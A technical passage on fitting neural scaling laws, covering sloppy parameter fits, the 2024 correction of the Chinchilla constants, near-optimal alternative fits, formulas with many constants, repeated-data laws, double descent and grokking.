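Physicists and biologists call a model whose fit has such a valley "sloppy". Researchers first described the pattern in models of biochemical networks, and *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) reviews later cases from fields as distant as accelerator design and insect flight. The data fix a few "stiff" combinations of constants and leave the "sloppy" combinations nearly free. In the invented ladder, ψ is stiff, and raising B while lowering A to keep ψ the same moves the fit in the sloppy direction. More data of the same kind may not help much. In the idealised fits described in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, many constants remained very poorly determined even with a large amount of perfect data.

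Predictions can be precise even when the constants are not, because the acceptable sets of constants lie along the sloppy directions, where the model's output barely changes. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) argues this for nonlinear models in general. It also holds for the invented ladder, as long as the new network has 20 tokens per parameter too. A prediction for 200 tokens per parameter depends on a different combination of A and B, so knowing ψ precisely does not make that prediction more precise.

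Sloppiness is also different from a failure of identification, as *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) and *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) argue. The condition number describes the valley's shape, but the valley's length also depends on the noise and the number of runs. With enough precise runs, even a valley much longer than it is wide can be short. A high condition number is therefore a reason to calculate the uncertainty of each constant before using it.

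### A coverage test for the ladder

Varying the number of tokens per parameter separates the two terms, because runs of the same size with different amounts of data differ only in the data term. Kricheli and colleagues turned this into a test that a team can apply before training anything. For each ratio k in the planned ladder, calculate k^−β, taking β from earlier work. Let V be the variance of these numbers and M the mean of their squares. The ladder passes if

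V ≥ (1 + M)²/κ

where κ is the largest condition number for A and B that the team will accept. Kricheli and colleagues use 100.

With β = 0.28, a ladder split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter has k^−β values of 0.432 and 0.187. These give V = 0.0151, which is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the ladder passes. With ratios of 20 and 100, V is 0.0061 and the threshold is 0.0128, so the ladder fails. A ladder with a single ratio has no variance and always fails. Adding ratios between the two extremes lowers V, so the distance between the extremes matters more than the number of ratios.

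The test is an approximation, derived for exponents that are almost equal. For the ladder with ratios of 20 and 100, the exact condition number on ten particular network sizes was 80, which meets the target after all. Across 432 ladders with two ratios, the exact condition number ranged from 0.06 to 3.4 times the approximate one. A team that has already chosen its values of N and D is better off calculating the exact number. The test covers only A and B, so passing it doesn't show that the data fix E or the exponents.

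### Experiments with narrow and varied ladders

To see whether coverage improves predictions, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 networks with 5 to 77 million parameters on five bodies of text. One design used 12 ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5. The other crossed ten network sizes with 12 amounts of data, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the smallest network reached about 55 tokens per parameter. The two designs had a similar total number of runs. They fitted four formulas to each design and tested the fits on the same held-out networks, which were larger or trained on more data than those used for fitting.

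The varied design had the smaller error in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. Its average error on the held-out networks was 0.156, against 0.237 for the narrow design. But the narrow design matched the runs used for fitting more closely, accounting for 98.5 per cent of the variance against 95.3 per cent for the varied design. Someone who chose the curve with the closer fit would therefore have chosen the one that predicted the held-out networks less accurately.

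The 97.3 per cent figure needs some care because the 1,500 comparisons reuse the same trained networks with different random starts for the optimiser, and are therefore far from 1,500 independent trials. The losing design had 12 ratios, so the experiment tested narrow coverage, not the single-ratio case in the theorem. The ratios were also far below those in common use. In a smaller experiment with ratios from 10 to 15, the varied design won 19 of 30 comparisons, which is compatible with chance.

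Varied ladders had no clear advantage with larger networks. Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of training runs and repeated the comparison. The varied subsets did better in 50 per cent of comparisons overall, and in 47 per cent in the five collections of fully trained runs, possibly because they weren't varied enough. None of the subsets at 1 billion parameters and above from those five collections passed the coverage test at a target of 100. When Kricheli and colleagues loosened the target until only the varied subset passed, it did better in between 53 and 76 per cent of comparisons. The argument that a narrow ladder leaves A and B undetermined is mathematical and doesn't depend on these results, but varied ladders have not yet been shown to improve forecasts at large scale.

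They also applied the test to published work. Of 206 candidates, 24 fitted a formula in both N and D to runs whose ratios could be recovered. Eleven passed and 13 failed, including three failures in which every run had the same ratio. The ladder that the Allen Institute for AI used for its OLMo models, with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, reached about half the threshold. Most of the failures exceeded the target condition number by less than a factor of four, so their split between size and data is weakly determined, but their curves may still be usable.

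Hoffmann's ladder passed the check easily. Its ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, and its variance was more than five times the threshold. But its constants were wrong and much less certain than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

### The correction of the 2022 Chinchilla constants

Besiroglu and colleagues discovered this in 2024 when they tried to repeat the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not released a table of their runs, so the replicators extracted data for 245 runs from a vector graphic in the original paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. The replicators set aside five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the Chinchilla form to the other 240.

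They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from the set, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the fitted values gives a standard error for each constant.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
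| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Two faults explain the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text. Because D is so large, this small change inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. They had also averaged the Huber penalty over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. They confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

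Early stopping also made the confidence intervals far too narrow, because the optimiser barely moved from its starting point on each resampled set and the fits all came out nearly the same. For the exponent a = β/(α + β), which determines how the best network size grows with compute (N ∝ C^a), Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80 per cent interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500.

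*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) checked the result using a different figure from the same paper. Sun and Xiao decoded 115 runs from the drawing instructions in the file, which avoids the imprecision of reading losses from colours. Their interval for a was 0.045 wide and centred on about 0.50. This confirms that the wide interval was not an artefact of how Besiroglu and colleagues read the graphic, though both studies depend on the same original training runs.

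At Chinchilla's scale, the published constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained from two other methods and used for Chinchilla. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, the refit is compatible with ratios from 4 to 40.

The correction also changed how the loss divides into terms much more than it changed the total. Chinchilla's predicted loss rises from 1.94 to 1.97 nats, but its data term falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The refit shows the pattern of a sloppy model, with a standard error under 4 per cent of the estimate for a but 62 per cent for B.

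### Mapping all the near-optimal fits

Bootstrapping starts from whichever fit the optimiser returns. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead looked for every set of constants that fits the same runs almost equally well. They call the existence of many such sets the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Their method, called branch and bound, examines whole boxes of constants at once, where a box is a range of values for each constant. They first rewrite the constants so that raising any of them never lowers the predicted loss of a run in the ladder. The lowest corner of a box then gives the lowest loss that any fit inside it can predict for a given run, and the highest corner gives the highest. If the measured loss lies outside that interval, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Combining these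 minimum misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the penalty of every fit in the box.

If that minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the whole box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the process. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest losses that near-optimal fits predict for a larger run.

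Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted L = E + A/C^α to ten synthetic points between 10^17 and 10^21 operations and found two fits whose penalties differed by less than 0.12 per cent. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, one fit implied needing 74.6 times as much compute as the other to reach the same loss. Poor optimisation can't explain the disagreement, because the better fit was provably within 0.02 per cent of the best possible penalty. But they designed the example to be ambiguous and used only ten points, with 2 per cent noise, so it proves that such ambiguity is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

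They also used four ladders of real training runs, with 81 to 149 runs each: Hoffmann's, Meta's for Llama 3, the open Delphi suite, and one from a study at Apple. On each ladder they ran the standard fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points and recorded the penalty it achieved. They then searched for other fits with an equal or lower penalty that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the ladder, the two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss.

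These factors sound larger than the disagreement about loss because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, at 300 times the largest compute in Hoffmann's ladder, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 0.05 nats. Someone who needs to know the loss to within 0.1 nats may find the range acceptable, but someone budgeting for a target loss would not.

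### Separating poor optimisation from ambiguous data

Part of the spread on the real ladders comes from the optimiser. Branch and bound showed that the standard fits had penalties between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. Since each band includes every fit at least as good as the standard one, a poor standard fit lets in more fits and widens the band. Using more starting points usually narrowed the band, though on the Llama 3 ladder 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125 did. Some of the poor optimisation may have arisen because Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the penalty over runs and left the optimiser's stopping rule at its default, a combination much like the one that misled Hoffmann and colleagues.

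The remaining spread comes from the data, but nobody has yet measured it on these ladders. Computing guaranteed bands for five constants at a tight tolerance required more compute than was available, so Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extremes by local search. For any given bar, the true band cannot be narrower than the one they found. A better standard fit would raise the bar and narrow the band by an unknown amount.

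The set of fits within some tolerance of the minimum penalty, such as 1 per cent, is also not a confidence interval. A 95 per cent confidence procedure should capture the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments, so it has to account for the noise and the number of runs, which a fixed tolerance ignores. If the penalty is squared error and the noise is independent and normally distributed, a tolerance can be roughly converted to a confidence level. With m runs and p constants, the 95 per cent region contains fits whose total squared error exceeds the minimum by up to a fraction pF/(m − p), where F is a value from a standard statistical table.

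For ten runs and three constants, that fraction is about 186 per cent, so the 1 per cent tolerance in the synthetic example was much stricter than the noise alone would justify. For the four real ladders, the fraction is between about 8 and 15 per cent. A standard fit 2 per cent above the minimum is well within that range, so the spread among fits as good as that one reflects real ambiguity in the data. A fit 180 per cent above the minimum is far outside it, and many of the curves in its band would be inconsistent with the data. These percentages are only a guide, because the Huber penalty behaves differently from squared error.

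Both kinds of range also depend on the formula being right. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated their synthetic points from two power laws joined at a kink, with no floor. At 300 times the range, every fit within 1 per cent of the best penalty predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239. The curve that generated the points falls to about 0.045 there, far below all of these predictions. The fits used E to account for the bend in the data, as if the loss were starting to level off.

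### Reading the terms as causes

The usual reading of the Chinchilla form treats its terms as measured parts of the loss. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside show how fragile that division is. These networks had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the formula fits them badly. Restoring them raises B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, and moves β from 0.366 to 0.452 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. The sum of E and the data term hardly changes within the fitted range:

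| Training tokens | Without the five runs | With the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.82 + 0.46 = 2.28 | 1.89 + 0.38 = 2.27 |
| 100 billion | 1.82 + 0.20 = 2.01 | 1.89 + 0.13 = 2.02 |
| 10 trillion | 1.82 + 0.04 = 1.85 | 1.89 + 0.02 = 1.91 |

At 100 billion tokens, the two fits give sums within 0.01 nats of each other. The part due to limited data is 0.20 nats in the first fit and 0.13 in the second, so the second fit's estimate of how much a developer could still gain from unlimited text is about a third lower.

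The irreducible loss, E, is no better established. It is the formula's prediction for an infinitely large network with infinite data, and the losses in Hoffmann's graphic run from about 2 to 5 nats, so E is an extrapolation. Anyone with the data can check how well the runs determine E by fixing it at several values, such as 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, refitting the other four constants each time, and comparing the penalties. If the penalties hardly differ, the runs do not determine E.

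Varied ladders can fail this way too. In one pair of fits to Wikipedia text, Kricheli and colleagues found that the narrow design implied that the best network size grows as C^0.36, while the varied design implied C^0.68. Additional compute should go mostly to data under the first exponent and mostly to parameters under the second. The varied fit also put E at zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly.

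Some causal claims still hold because they don't depend on how the fit splits the loss among its terms. Comparing two runs with the same N and recipe but different amounts of data measures the effect of that change directly, whatever the values of B and β. The claim that limited data accounts for 0.20 nats of the loss does depend on the split, because it compares a run with one on unlimited data, which nobody can train.

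## Checking for too many constants and for assumed non-generalisation

A formula with more constants than the Chinchilla form will usually fit the runs in the ladder more closely, whether or not it predicts the next run better. With enough constants it could fit any curve, so a close fit would be no evidence about how loss depends on N or D. A formula with very few constants can also mislead if it assumes that a network only memorises its training examples and never applies what it has learned to new ones. People confuse these faults because a formula with either one can fit the runs very well. Removing constants fixes only the excess flexibility, since a formula that assumes pure memorisation may have just two constants.

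### Formulas that can follow any curve

Many scaling curves bend when plotted on log-log axes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ), with i running from 1 to n

Here y is a loss or an error rate, and x is one input, such as D or C. The floor a corresponds to E, and with n = 0 the formula is an ordinary power law above a floor. Each of the n breaks adds three constants. Break i happens around x = dᵢ, cᵢ is the change in steepness, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. When x is far below d₁, the bracket is almost exactly 1. When x is far above d₁, the bracket behaves like (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the slope of the reducible loss changes from −c₀ to −(c₀ + c₁). A negative c₁ makes the curve flatten or even rise.

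With n breaks, the formula has 3 + 3n constants, so 6 for one break and 12 for three. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version with several inputs can approximate any positive continuous function over a bounded range, given enough breaks. On log axes, each break acts like one hidden unit of a small neural network, and such networks are known to have this property.

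A break beyond the last run barely changes the loss of the runs before it. Suppose the break is at ten times the largest run in the ladder, with f₁ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.3. At the largest run, the bracket is (1 + 0.1⁵)^(−0.06), which lowers the reducible loss by less than one part in a million, far less than the change from repeating a run with another random seed. Changing c₁ to −0.3 raises the loss by an equally small amount. Both broken curves therefore fit the ladder as well as the unbroken one does. At 100 times the largest run, the first break halves the reducible loss and the second doubles it, so if the unbroken curve predicts 0.20 nats there, the broken ones predict 0.10 and 0.40.

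A gradual break is easier to detect in advance. With f₁ = 1, the same break would already lower the reducible loss of the largest run by 2.8 per cent. But a slightly different floor or exponent could account for most of such a gentle bend, so the break would still be hard to locate from the fit.

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of their method on a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 bits, and the network has to work out whether an odd number of four particular bits are on, without being told which four. Networks show no visible progress on this task for the first few hundred training steps. A formula fitted to data close enough to the point where progress begins could extrapolate past it. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging over an unlimited number of runs, and found that the fitted points still had to lie near a break for the formula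 to predict what came after.

### What extra constants should cost

Statisticians have standard ways to charge a formula for its constants. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) each add a penalty to a measure of misfit, and the formula with the lowest total wins. For m runs, k constants and normally distributed residuals whose squares sum to S,

AIC = m ln(S/m) + 2k

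BIC = m ln(S/m) + k ln m

With 240 runs, one extra break adds 6 to the AIC penalty and 16.4 to the BIC penalty. The break therefore has to reduce the sum of squares by at least 2.5 per cent to improve AIC, and by at least 6.6 per cent to improve BIC. BIC is closely related to counting the bits in a description, and for 240 runs its penalty is about 4 bits per constant. AIC is designed to estimate the error on new data of the same kind, which is why its penalty is smaller when m is large.

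A curve with a break beyond the last run would score worse on both criteria, because the break adds three constants without improving the fit. But a short description of the ladder is no evidence against such a break. The penalty for extra constants also doesn't depend on how far anyone plans to extrapolate, and both criteria treat the m residuals as independent. If an analyst enters fifty checkpoints from each training run as fifty separate runs, m will be much too large, and weak evidence for an extra term will look strong.

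An analyst can check for too many constants without counting them by fitting each formula to some of the runs and measuring its error on the rest. A term that only fits noise tends to increase this held-out error. If the analyst picks the held-out runs at random, most will have fitted runs on every side, so the test measures interpolation. Holding out the largest runs is closer to making a forecast.

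*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) applies both tests to several formulas, including its own, which has eight constants. On Hoffmann's runs, two rival formulas had lower error than the eight-constant formula when the held-out runs were chosen at random. When the held-out runs were the tenth with the most compute, the eight-constant formula had about half the error of the better rival. Error on the fitted runs would have been a poor guide to this result. The Chinchilla form had an error of 1.8 per cent on the fitted runs and 2.3 per cent on the largest held-out runs, while the eight-constant formula had 1.4 and 0.8 per cent.

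### Extra terms that improved forecasts

Two recent formulas with many more constants than the Chinchilla form have outperformed it on larger held-out runs. The unified law of Caballero and colleagues extends the broken law to several inputs at once, such as the number of steps, dataset size, learning rate and N. It adds broken power laws together and uses reciprocals to impose ceilings. For instance, the expression (Q⁻¹ + a⁻¹)⁻¹ is close to Q when Q is small and levels off at a when Q is large, as an error rate does when a network is only guessing. A separate part of the formula rises when the network overfits, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones.

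To choose the number of breaks, they set aside part of the fitting data as a validation set, chosen so that no remaining run was larger than a validation run in every input. Extra breaks therefore had to improve a small extrapolation before they could enter the final fit. They then compared the fitted law with other formulas on points they had not used for fitting or validation. The unified law had the lowest error on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and on 8 of 9 language tasks. On Hoffmann's losses, its error was 0.4 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the Chinchilla form.

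The most informative comparison was with three stripped-down versions of the unified law. Given enough breaks, these can represent the same curves as the full law, but they leave out some of its additions and ceilings. If flexibility alone explained the improvement, they should have done as well. On language runs that varied N, the number of tokens processed and the number of distinct tokens, their errors were between 1.5 and 2.0 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the full law. On Hoffmann's losses, the best stripped-down version's error was within 0.1 percentage points of the full law's, a difference no larger than the uncertainty. Caballero and colleagues based some of these structural choices on how real curves bend, so the tests may not be entirely independent of the design.

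They also argue that adding relevant inputs can only make predictions more accurate, because conditioning on more variables never increases entropy. This is true if we already know how the outcome depends on the inputs. But if we have to estimate that dependence from a few hundred runs, each new input adds constants to fit, and the forecasts can get worse.

The other formula is Farseer, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Predictable Scale (Part II) Farseer*. It has nine constants:

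L(N, D) = exp(a₁N^a₂ + a₃) + exp(b₁N^b₂ + b₃) / D^β(N), where β(N) = exp(c₁N^c₂ + c₃)

Farseer differs from the Chinchilla form mainly in that its data exponent β depends on N. Under the Chinchilla form, doubling D lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one, whereas under Farseer the amount can differ. Li and colleagues fitted the formula to about 400 runs, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. They then tested it on seven held-back runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest fitted run. Bryant and Liu repeated that test and confirmed that Farseer predicts the seven runs much better than the Chinchilla form, which overestimates their losses. Bryant and Liu's own formula did at least as well as Farseer with one fewer constant.

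They also tested the formulas on other ladders. The table gives typical percentage errors on the top tenth of each ladder by compute.

| Formula | Constants | Hoffmann's runs | Farseer's runs | Runs with repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve in one input | 3 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Chinchilla form | 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
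| Broken law with two breaks, in one input | 9 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 9.5 |

The number of constants does not predict these results well. The broken law has six more constants than the S-shaped curve but does no better, because both reduce N and D to a single number, and adding bends to the curve cannot then separate the effects of N and D. Farseer does better than the Chinchilla form when each network is trained on its data only once, the case it was designed for, but loses this advantage when data are repeated.

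### Separate constants for every model family

An analyst can also add constants without lengthening the formula, by fitting it separately to each dataset, model family or range of compute. Fitting five constants to each of forty families gives 200 constants. Each curve may fit its own family well, but the forty curves together can't be used to predict a new family. The analyst has assumed that nothing learned from one family carries over to the next, so they have to train a new ladder of models to predict each new family.

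But one set of constants does not fit every family. Choshen and colleagues estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from their collection of published models and found that all five constants often differ dramatically between families. They then tried a compromise, taking A and α, which describe the effect of model size, from earlier work on one family and estimating only E, B and β for each new one. This method doesn't require models of different sizes from the new family, and a single training run can be enough.

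This sometimes worked very well. For the OLMo family, checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter models were enough to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1 per cent. It failed for T5-Pile, which has an encoder as well as a decoder, unlike the decoder-only families, and for OPT. Predictions for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model were off by 37 per cent when made from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15 per cent when made from a 30-billion-parameter one. Assuming that the large model would be no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18 per cent across all the families. Borrowed constants can therefore give worse predictions than using no scaling law, and these failures could be detected only because the large models had already been trained.

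Choshen and colleagues also suggest that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than their five constants imply. Across model families, three dimensions accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in the constants, mainly because A rises and falls with α, and B with β. If this pattern reflects how networks behave, a formula with three constants could replace the usual one. But fitting errors could produce much of the same pattern, since a fit that overestimates α has to raise A to match the same losses. One could test this by imposing the relation on a new family and checking whether the three-constant formula predicts its larger models better than the five-constant one.

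Statisticians call the middle course partial pooling. The analyst assumes that each family's constants come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the constants. The estimates for a family with many runs then depend mostly on its own runs, while those for a family with a single run stay close to the average. To check whether the pooling helps, the analyst can leave out one whole family at a time and predict its results from the other families.

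Hu and colleagues took pooling much further and replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained to extrapolate the course of other networks' training. Their network has 19.5 million weights, far more than any formula above has constants, and it learned from 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs on 66 tasks. It predicts accuracy on these tasks instead of loss. Given the accuracies from the first 20 per cent of a new run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points.

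The usual method fits a logistic curve with four constants from loss to accuracy for each task, which makes 264 constants for the 66 tasks. Its average error was 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future losses. It also cannot predict a 67th task. When Hu and colleagues hid 13 of the tasks during training, the neural predictor still did better on them than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. It also did better on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had trained on runs of at most 1 billion. Its huge number of weights did not hurt its predictions here, because thousands of curves shared the same weights and the test runs came from outside the training set.

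The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the neural predictor uses early accuracies from the run it has to predict and the logistic curve does not. A version of the predictor that used only those accuracies, and no losses, achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement. But access to them can't be the whole explanation, because a third method, a network trained on artificial learning curves, used the same first 20 per cent of the run and did only about as well as the logistic curve. The larger limitation is that the predictor needs the first fifth of a training run, so it cannot compare two values of N for a run that nobody has started.

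### A power law from pure memory

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes a learner that produces a smooth power law without generalising at all, so such a curve does not by itself show that a network is learning something general. The learner's world consists of separate cases, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with one correct answer. The learner stores every case it sees with its answer. It answers correctly when a stored case comes up again, and it is always wrong on a case it has not seen.

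Suppose case i comes up with probability θᵢ = 0.608/i², where 0.608 makes the probabilities add up to 1. After n examples, the chance that the learner has never seen case i is (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nθᵢ). It makes an error when the next case is one it hasn't seen, so its expected error rate is

Σ θᵢ · (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ ≈ ½ · √(0.608π/n) ≈ 0.69/√n

where the middle step replaces the sum with an integral. The error rate is 0.069 after 100 examples and 0.0069 after 10,000. On log-log axes this is a straight line with slope −0.5.

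Other frequency distributions give other slopes. If frequencies fall as 1/i^(1+s), the error falls as n^(−s/(1+s)). Frequencies falling as 1/i^1.58 give an exponent of 0.37, about the same as the corrected β for Hoffmann's runs. If each unseen case adds a fixed number of nats to the loss, the loss follows the same power law as the error rate. A reader could not tell from the curve alone, or from a test on held-out examples from the same source, that the learner was not generalising, because most of those examples repeat common cases.

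After 10,000 examples, the learner has stored only about 138 different cases. If a tester then changes the mix of cases by picking evenly from the first 1,000, the learner will be wrong about 87 per cent of the time, although the power law predicts 0.7 per cent. Separating the test cases by whether they appeared in training would also show that the learner does not generalise. Its error on new cases stays at 100 per cent however large n becomes, whereas the error on them of a learner that generalises falls as n grows.

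By that test, Hutter's model is false as a literal description of neural networks, which often give right answers to questions that were not in their training data. Simplicity is a reason to choose between models that agree with the evidence, so it doesn't justify favouring this one, as some people do. One could repair the model by letting the learner answer correctly whenever a new case is close enough to a stored one. The learner would then generalise a little, and its exponent would depend on how densely examples cover the space of possible inputs. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues derive power laws from related assumptions, as the Alignment Newsletter explains.

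### Formulas for repeated data

Once a training run goes over the same text more than once, any formula has to assume something about how much a network gains from examples it has already seen. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that each further pass is worth less than the last. If a run has U distinct tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, they replace D in the Chinchilla form with

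D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. If R* were 15, four passes would count as 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, 40 passes would count as 14.9, and no number of passes could count as more than 16. The formula treats N in a similar way, which brings the total to seven constants. It allows repetition to stop helping but not to do harm.

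Bryant and Liu wanted a formula that also covers harm. They point out three failures of the Chinchilla form outside the conditions it was designed for.

- Its loss grows without limit as D shrinks. With the corrected constants, 1,000 tokens of data give a data term of about 166 nats, while guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens costs only 10.4.
- A larger N always lowers the loss, so the formula cannot represent a network that is too large for its data.
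- It has one symbol, D, for both the number of distinct tokens and the total number of tokens processed.

Their replacement, with T for the total number of tokens processed, is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss from giving every token equal probability, so it follows from the vocabulary size and doesn't need fitting. The three terms of h stand for too small a network, too little training, and overfitting. The formula reduces to the Chinchilla form when h is small, T equals U, and the overfitting term is negligible. The overfitting term grows with N when U is fixed, so there is a best network size even with unlimited compute.

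They tested the formula on nine sets of runs. Four were their own small experiments with repeated data, on handwritten digits, photographs, a physics simulation and children's stories. The other five were published ladders of language models. They ran two tests on each set, holding out the tenth or so of runs with the most compute in one and the most distinct data in the other. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. They describe these wins as highly significant, but they calculated significance by counting 200 resamples of the same runs as independent trials.

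The fitted constants do not always support the names of the terms. No network in Hoffmann's runs saw any text twice, so the data provide little basis for measuring overfitting. Yet the overfitting term made up 64 per cent of h at the centre of the ladder. It barely depended on N (γ = 0.013), so in practice it was a second power law in the amount of data. Forecasts on the published ladders improved when Bryant and Liu simplified the term to c·(N/U)^γ, which has one fewer constant.

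Their formula also assumes a form of non-generalisation. Before choosing it, they listed limits that any formula should satisfy, including that an infinitely large network trained on finite data has the same loss as guessing. None of their experiments could test that limit, and there is evidence against it. Researchers can calculate exactly what certain infinitely wide networks would learn, and Arora and colleagues reported in 2019 that one such network classified about 77 per cent of held-out images correctly on a test with ten categories, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The assumption causes little error within the fitted range. For handwritten digits, making the network ten times larger increases the overfitting term by only 29 per cent. The assumption would matter if someone used the formula to argue that very large networks must fail on small datasets.

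### Double descent and grokking

Two known effects can make a temporary stage look like a permanent limit in a fitted curve. One is double descent, in which the error on new examples first falls as networks grow, then rises to a peak around the size at which a network can just fit every training example, and then falls again. In an invented example, networks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 million parameters have error rates of 12, 10, 11 and 14 per cent. A formula with an overfitting term would fit these four points well and predict that larger networks do worse still. But if the error peaks at 10 million parameters, a network of 100 million might have an error rate of 9 per cent.

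Bryant and Liu acknowledge that their formula is smooth and cannot represent such a peak. They also saw no peak in their experiments. They suggest this is partly because they recorded the lowest loss each run reached, which tends to remove the peak, and partly because a narrow peak could fall between the network sizes they trained.

Grokking is a similar delay within a single run. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. In one case, a network answered almost all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do equally well on the missing entries. At step 10,000, someone fitting a curve to its accuracy on the missing entries would have seen an almost flat line near chance. AIC and BIC would both have favoured a constant, and that person would naturally have concluded that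 the network was a memoriser like Hutter's.

In both effects, as researchers usually describe them, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly while failing on new ones. Recording the training loss alongside the held-out loss would therefore give some warning. A language model that passes once over a huge body of text never reaches that state, so these effects are a greater concern when training makes many passes over a small dataset. Late changes are still possible in a single pass, though. The networks in the sparse parity experiment never saw the same data twice, and they also went a long time without visible progress.

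### Telling a justified term from a rescue

Adding a term after a failed forecast can make any miss disappear. Suppose a formula has a floor of 1.80 nats and a reducible loss that falls as x^(−0.15), with 0.40 nats remaining at the largest run in the ladder. It predicts a loss of 2.08 at ten times that scale. The team trains the network and gets 2.15. A sharp break can account for the difference, but a single new run can't determine where the break is:

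| Position of the break | Loss at 10 times the ladder | Predicted loss at 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 2.08 (measured: 2.15) | 2.00 |
| At the largest run in the ladder | 2.15 | 2.11 |
| At 5 times the largest run | 2.15 | 2.30 |

Both broken curves pass exactly through the new run, but the loss continues to fall slowly on one and has started to rise on the other. The team has made its fit match the known data without learning whether the loss will fall or rise.

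An extra term is justified if someone proposed it before seeing the data it explains, or if it correctly predicts runs that were not used to fit it. Suppose the team had run out of fresh text at the end of the ladder and had already estimated R* from smaller runs with repeated data. If the repeated-data formula had then predicted 2.15 in advance, the simpler formula's miss would support the extra constants. Farseer meets the second condition with its seven larger runs, at least up to about five times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

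## Testing whether a mechanism explains the curve

Theorists can derive a power law from several accounts of what a network gains from more parameters or data, so a proposed mechanism has to meet much the same standard as an extra term in a formula.

### Ways to derive a power law

One explanation is geometric. An image with a million pixels takes a million numbers to describe, but pictures of a single object turning on a table vary in only one way. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that networks treat their data as points on a surface, or manifold, with a fairly small number of dimensions d. Extra parameters let a network cut the manifold into smaller regions.

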